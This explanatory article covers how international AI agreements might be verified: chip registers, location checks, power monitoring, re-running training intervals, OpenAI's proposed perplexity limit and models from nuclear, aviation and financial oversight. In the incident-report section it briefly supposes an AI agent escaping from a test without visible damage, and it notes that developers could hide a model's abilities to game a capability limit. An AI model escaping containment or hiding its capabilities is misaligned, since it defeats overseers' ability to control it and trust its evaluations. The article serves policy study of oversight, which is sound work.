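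Common evaluations need more access. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay (2026) led the work on safe AI at the Geneva Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, they call for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and suggest that the UN build a common baseline from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments and the G7 code of conduct. Testers would also need to know that the model they test is the one customers get. The developer can give them a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which changes if anyone changes even one weight, but someone still has to confirm that the servers are running the weights with that fingerprint.

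Even a willing company limits what an outside evaluator can publish. METR, an American non-profit that assesses frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, but a foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe the conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices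 and report incidents.

States may easily sign a ban on a specific use of AI, such as designing biological weapons, but it may be nearly impossible to check because a violator could run a downloaded model on eight chips in a basement. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Western governments began to understand only when one of its scientists defected in 1989.

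Large training runs are easier to find than a basement laboratory because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But after finding the building, inspectors would also have to determine what the chips inside it were doing.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with a limit on AI training. Some rely on existing equipment, but no AI treaty uses any of these methods.

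| Method | What it could show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Manufacturers and licensing officials have partial records; no international register exists |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has developed optional software |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the building and equipment match the owner's declaration | Nuclear inspectors do similar work; AI has no international inspectorate |
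| Satellite and infrared images | Large undeclared sites | Researchers and intelligence agencies already use them |
| Power monitoring | Whether a cluster is training a model or serving users | Research |
| Network monitoring | Whether many chips are working on one job | Research |
| Partial re-running | Whether a cluster did the work its owner declared | Research |

A chip register could start at the factory, since TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a number, and owners would report every sale, move and breakdown. The register would miss many older chips, including those smugglers have already taken to China.

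Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a question to a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the answer arrives two milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. An answer from Shanghai, nearly 4,000 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. An owner could unplug the chip, but the missing answer would be a reason to send an inspector.

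*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could compare a data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms full of chips, adapting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants. Cameras could then show whether anyone removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Infrared satellite images could help find undeclared sites by their heat. A cluster of 20,000 modern chips uses about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. But an aluminium smelter can use more than ten times that, so a government might hide a cluster beside one.

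Power use may also help to distinguish training a model from running it for users. During training, thousands of chips go through the same steps together, so their power use rises and falls in unison. When a cluster answers users' questions, its power use follows their daily pattern of activity. An operator could disguise training by running pointless calculations at the same time, but it would have to pay for the extra chips and electricity.

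Chips training a model also exchange results constantly. Inspectors could meter the cables between small groups of chips, or limit how much data they carry. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups couldn't easily work together to train a frontier model. Both the owner and the inspector would have to examine the meter's design, because the owner would worry that it was a spying device and the inspector would worry that the owner had tampered with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that methods aimed at AI chips would fail if developers learned to train effectively on thousands of scattered consumer devices.

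### How many sites would inspectors have to visit?

Suppose a country declares 500 data centres, and five of them are breaking the rules. Inspectors choose 50 at random. They miss all five violations only if every violating site is among the 450 they don't visit, so the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496) ≈ 41%

| Sites inspected | Chance of finding at least one of five violating sites | Chance if only one site is violating |
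|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 10% |
| 65 | 50% | 13% |
| 200 | 92% | 40% |

With the 4-point penalty from the earlier example, 200 inspections would deter a cheat but 50 would not. Even 200 would probably miss the violation if a clever cheat put all of it in one place.

Choosing sites at random works poorly when some matter much more than others. If only 40 of the 500 sites have enough chips to train a frontier model, inspectors can visit all 40 and ignore most of the rest.

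Visits to declared sites will never reveal an undeclared one. If a country declares 500 data centres and hides a 501st inside a mountain, inspectors would need satellite images, electricity records, a gap in the chip register or a tip from somebody who works there to find it.

### What did the cluster compute?

An inspector standing in front of 20,000 chips can't see whether they are training a weather model or a system that finds military secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to find out, which is to repeat some of the work elsewhere. It might go like this:

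1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each copy, but not the copy itself.
2. The inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
3. The operator sends the code, data and saved copies for those intervals to a data centre that both sides trust.
4. The trusted data centre repeats the calculations, checks that they lead from one copy to the next, and reports only yes or no.

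If the operator divided the run into 1,000 intervals and lied about 50 of them, repeating 50 randomly chosen intervals would expose a lie about 93 per cent of the time, using 5 per cent of the original computing power. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so inspectors would have to allow small differences between the original and repeated results, and a cheat might try to hide something in them.

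The operator also has to account for all the time its chips were available. Over 100 days, 20,000 chips provide 48 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs add up to 45 million, inspectors should ask about the other 3 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those hours would allow about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the 10²⁶ reference point for a frontier model, but a larger gap would be more worrying.

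This method can in principle answer the inspector's question without any person seeing the weights, but the code and weights still have to leave the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares their sensitivity, in a future where such checks are necessary, with that of the location of nuclear weapons. China would be reluctant to send them to a data centre full of American-designed chips, and the United States would have similar doubts about Chinese ones. Getting a yes-or-no answer this way is only a promising idea until engineers from both countries can take the trusted machines apart and satisfy themselves that nothing leaks.

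### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less, so OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For *N* tokens, with *pᵢ* the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

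perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards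 before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

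OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models to start the discussion. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If developers had agreed in February 2026 to stop after a further fall of 0.05, they would have reached the limit in more than two years at the old pace, but in just under four months at the new one. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change may be partly a measurement error. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

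In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward, and which accounts for much of what they can do. Kaplan also objected that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

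OpenAI's history supports the first objection. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

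Gaming is also a problem, because developers normally want their models to look good in tests but would want them to look bad under a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

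Larsen and colleagues also worry that if researchers kept inventing better training methods while companies waited to use them, a thief could steal the methods, or a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. They still support a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because governments and companies could add other limits later. This seems reasonable for a voluntary standard among companies that broadly want it to work, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty between rivals.

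A perplexity test would let rivals test a model without receiving its weights. A foreign tester could send a Chinese developer secret text and get back the probabilities the model assigns to it. But this would test only the model the developer chose to connect. The tester couldn't tell whether the developer was running a better one elsewhere, so verifying a capability limit would still require accounting for the developer's chips.

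### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

Chatham House's view that China cannot accept outside access to model weights is the think tank's judgment, not an official Chinese position. Still, it is consistent with the secrecy of both countries' developers. Re-running part of a training job would require that access.

The United States objects to the limit itself. At the UN in September, Trump said that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to ABC News. A country that expects to win gives up more by stopping than its rival does. The scores in the first table are equal for both states, but a state that is ahead might value the race at 4 and the agreement at 3. It would then refuse to sign under any inspection system.

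Shared incident reports and common tests largely avoid both objections, which may be why Altman and Amodei gave them so much attention at the Security Council. These measures don't cap anyone's progress, and testers can learn a good deal by using a developer's ordinary service. The US–China incident channel and the Paris Declaration are early steps in this direction. Domestic rules may limit American companies before an international agreement does. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Altman has suggested that talks about perplexity could support the standards developers promised under the White House Accord.

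Governments have changed their minds about inspections before. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection for decades, then accepted it in the 1987 treaty with the United States that banned intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory and measured what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

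### Nuclear inspectors, air crashes and bank regulators

GCSP argues that states start with narrow, practical measures for a new technology and add to them, and almost never begin by negotiating a complete system. Nuclear history supports this. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The IAEA began work 11 years later with a much smaller role.

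The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the declaration with measurements, seals and camera footage. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The system works partly because nuclear material is rare and gives off radiation that instruments can measure. Countries also get benefits in return, including access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance about their neighbours.

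Iraq showed the weakness of inspecting only declared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA later gained wider powers in countries that accept an additional agreement. North Korea showed that detecting a violation can fail to stop it. Inspectors found in 1992 that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent, but it kept them out of two suspect sites. No other government found a penalty that stopped it, and it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

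The greatest drawback of the IAEA as a model for AI is that it lets the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors. An AI agreement would have to apply most strictly to these two countries.

Aviation is a better model for incident reports. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, pilots have also reported mistakes and smaller incidents confidentially to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

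AI developers might report more near misses under a similar promise. But the promise shouldn't protect a company that hides an incident until journalists find it, or stop victims from suing. An airline can't hide a crash, but an AI developer may be the only witness when an agent escapes from a test and does no visible damage.

Politics can still keep lessons from reaching other countries. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators helped recover data from its recorders. Three years later, China hadn't published a final report, even though airlines all over the world fly the same aircraft.

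The Financial Stability Board asks for much less than nuclear inspectors do. Its members agree to let officials from other members review their financial rules. The reviewers send a questionnaire, discuss the answers with the country's regulators and publish a report with recommendations. They don't examine individual banks or demand commercial secrets, which helps explain why the United States went through a review in 2013 and China did in 2015. Members also know that a banking crisis abroad can reach them within days.

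Peer review depends on the reviewed country to act on the advice. The Financial Stability Board reviewed Switzerland in 2012, yet in March 2023 the Swiss government had to arrange an emergency takeover of Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks. A second review, in 2024, recommended stronger powers for the Swiss regulator.

Governments could start a similar review of the public institutes that test AI models, without needing to see anyone's weights. Officials from Japan and China could ask how the British institute chooses its tests, whether it can get a model before release, and whether a developer can stop it from publishing a bad result.
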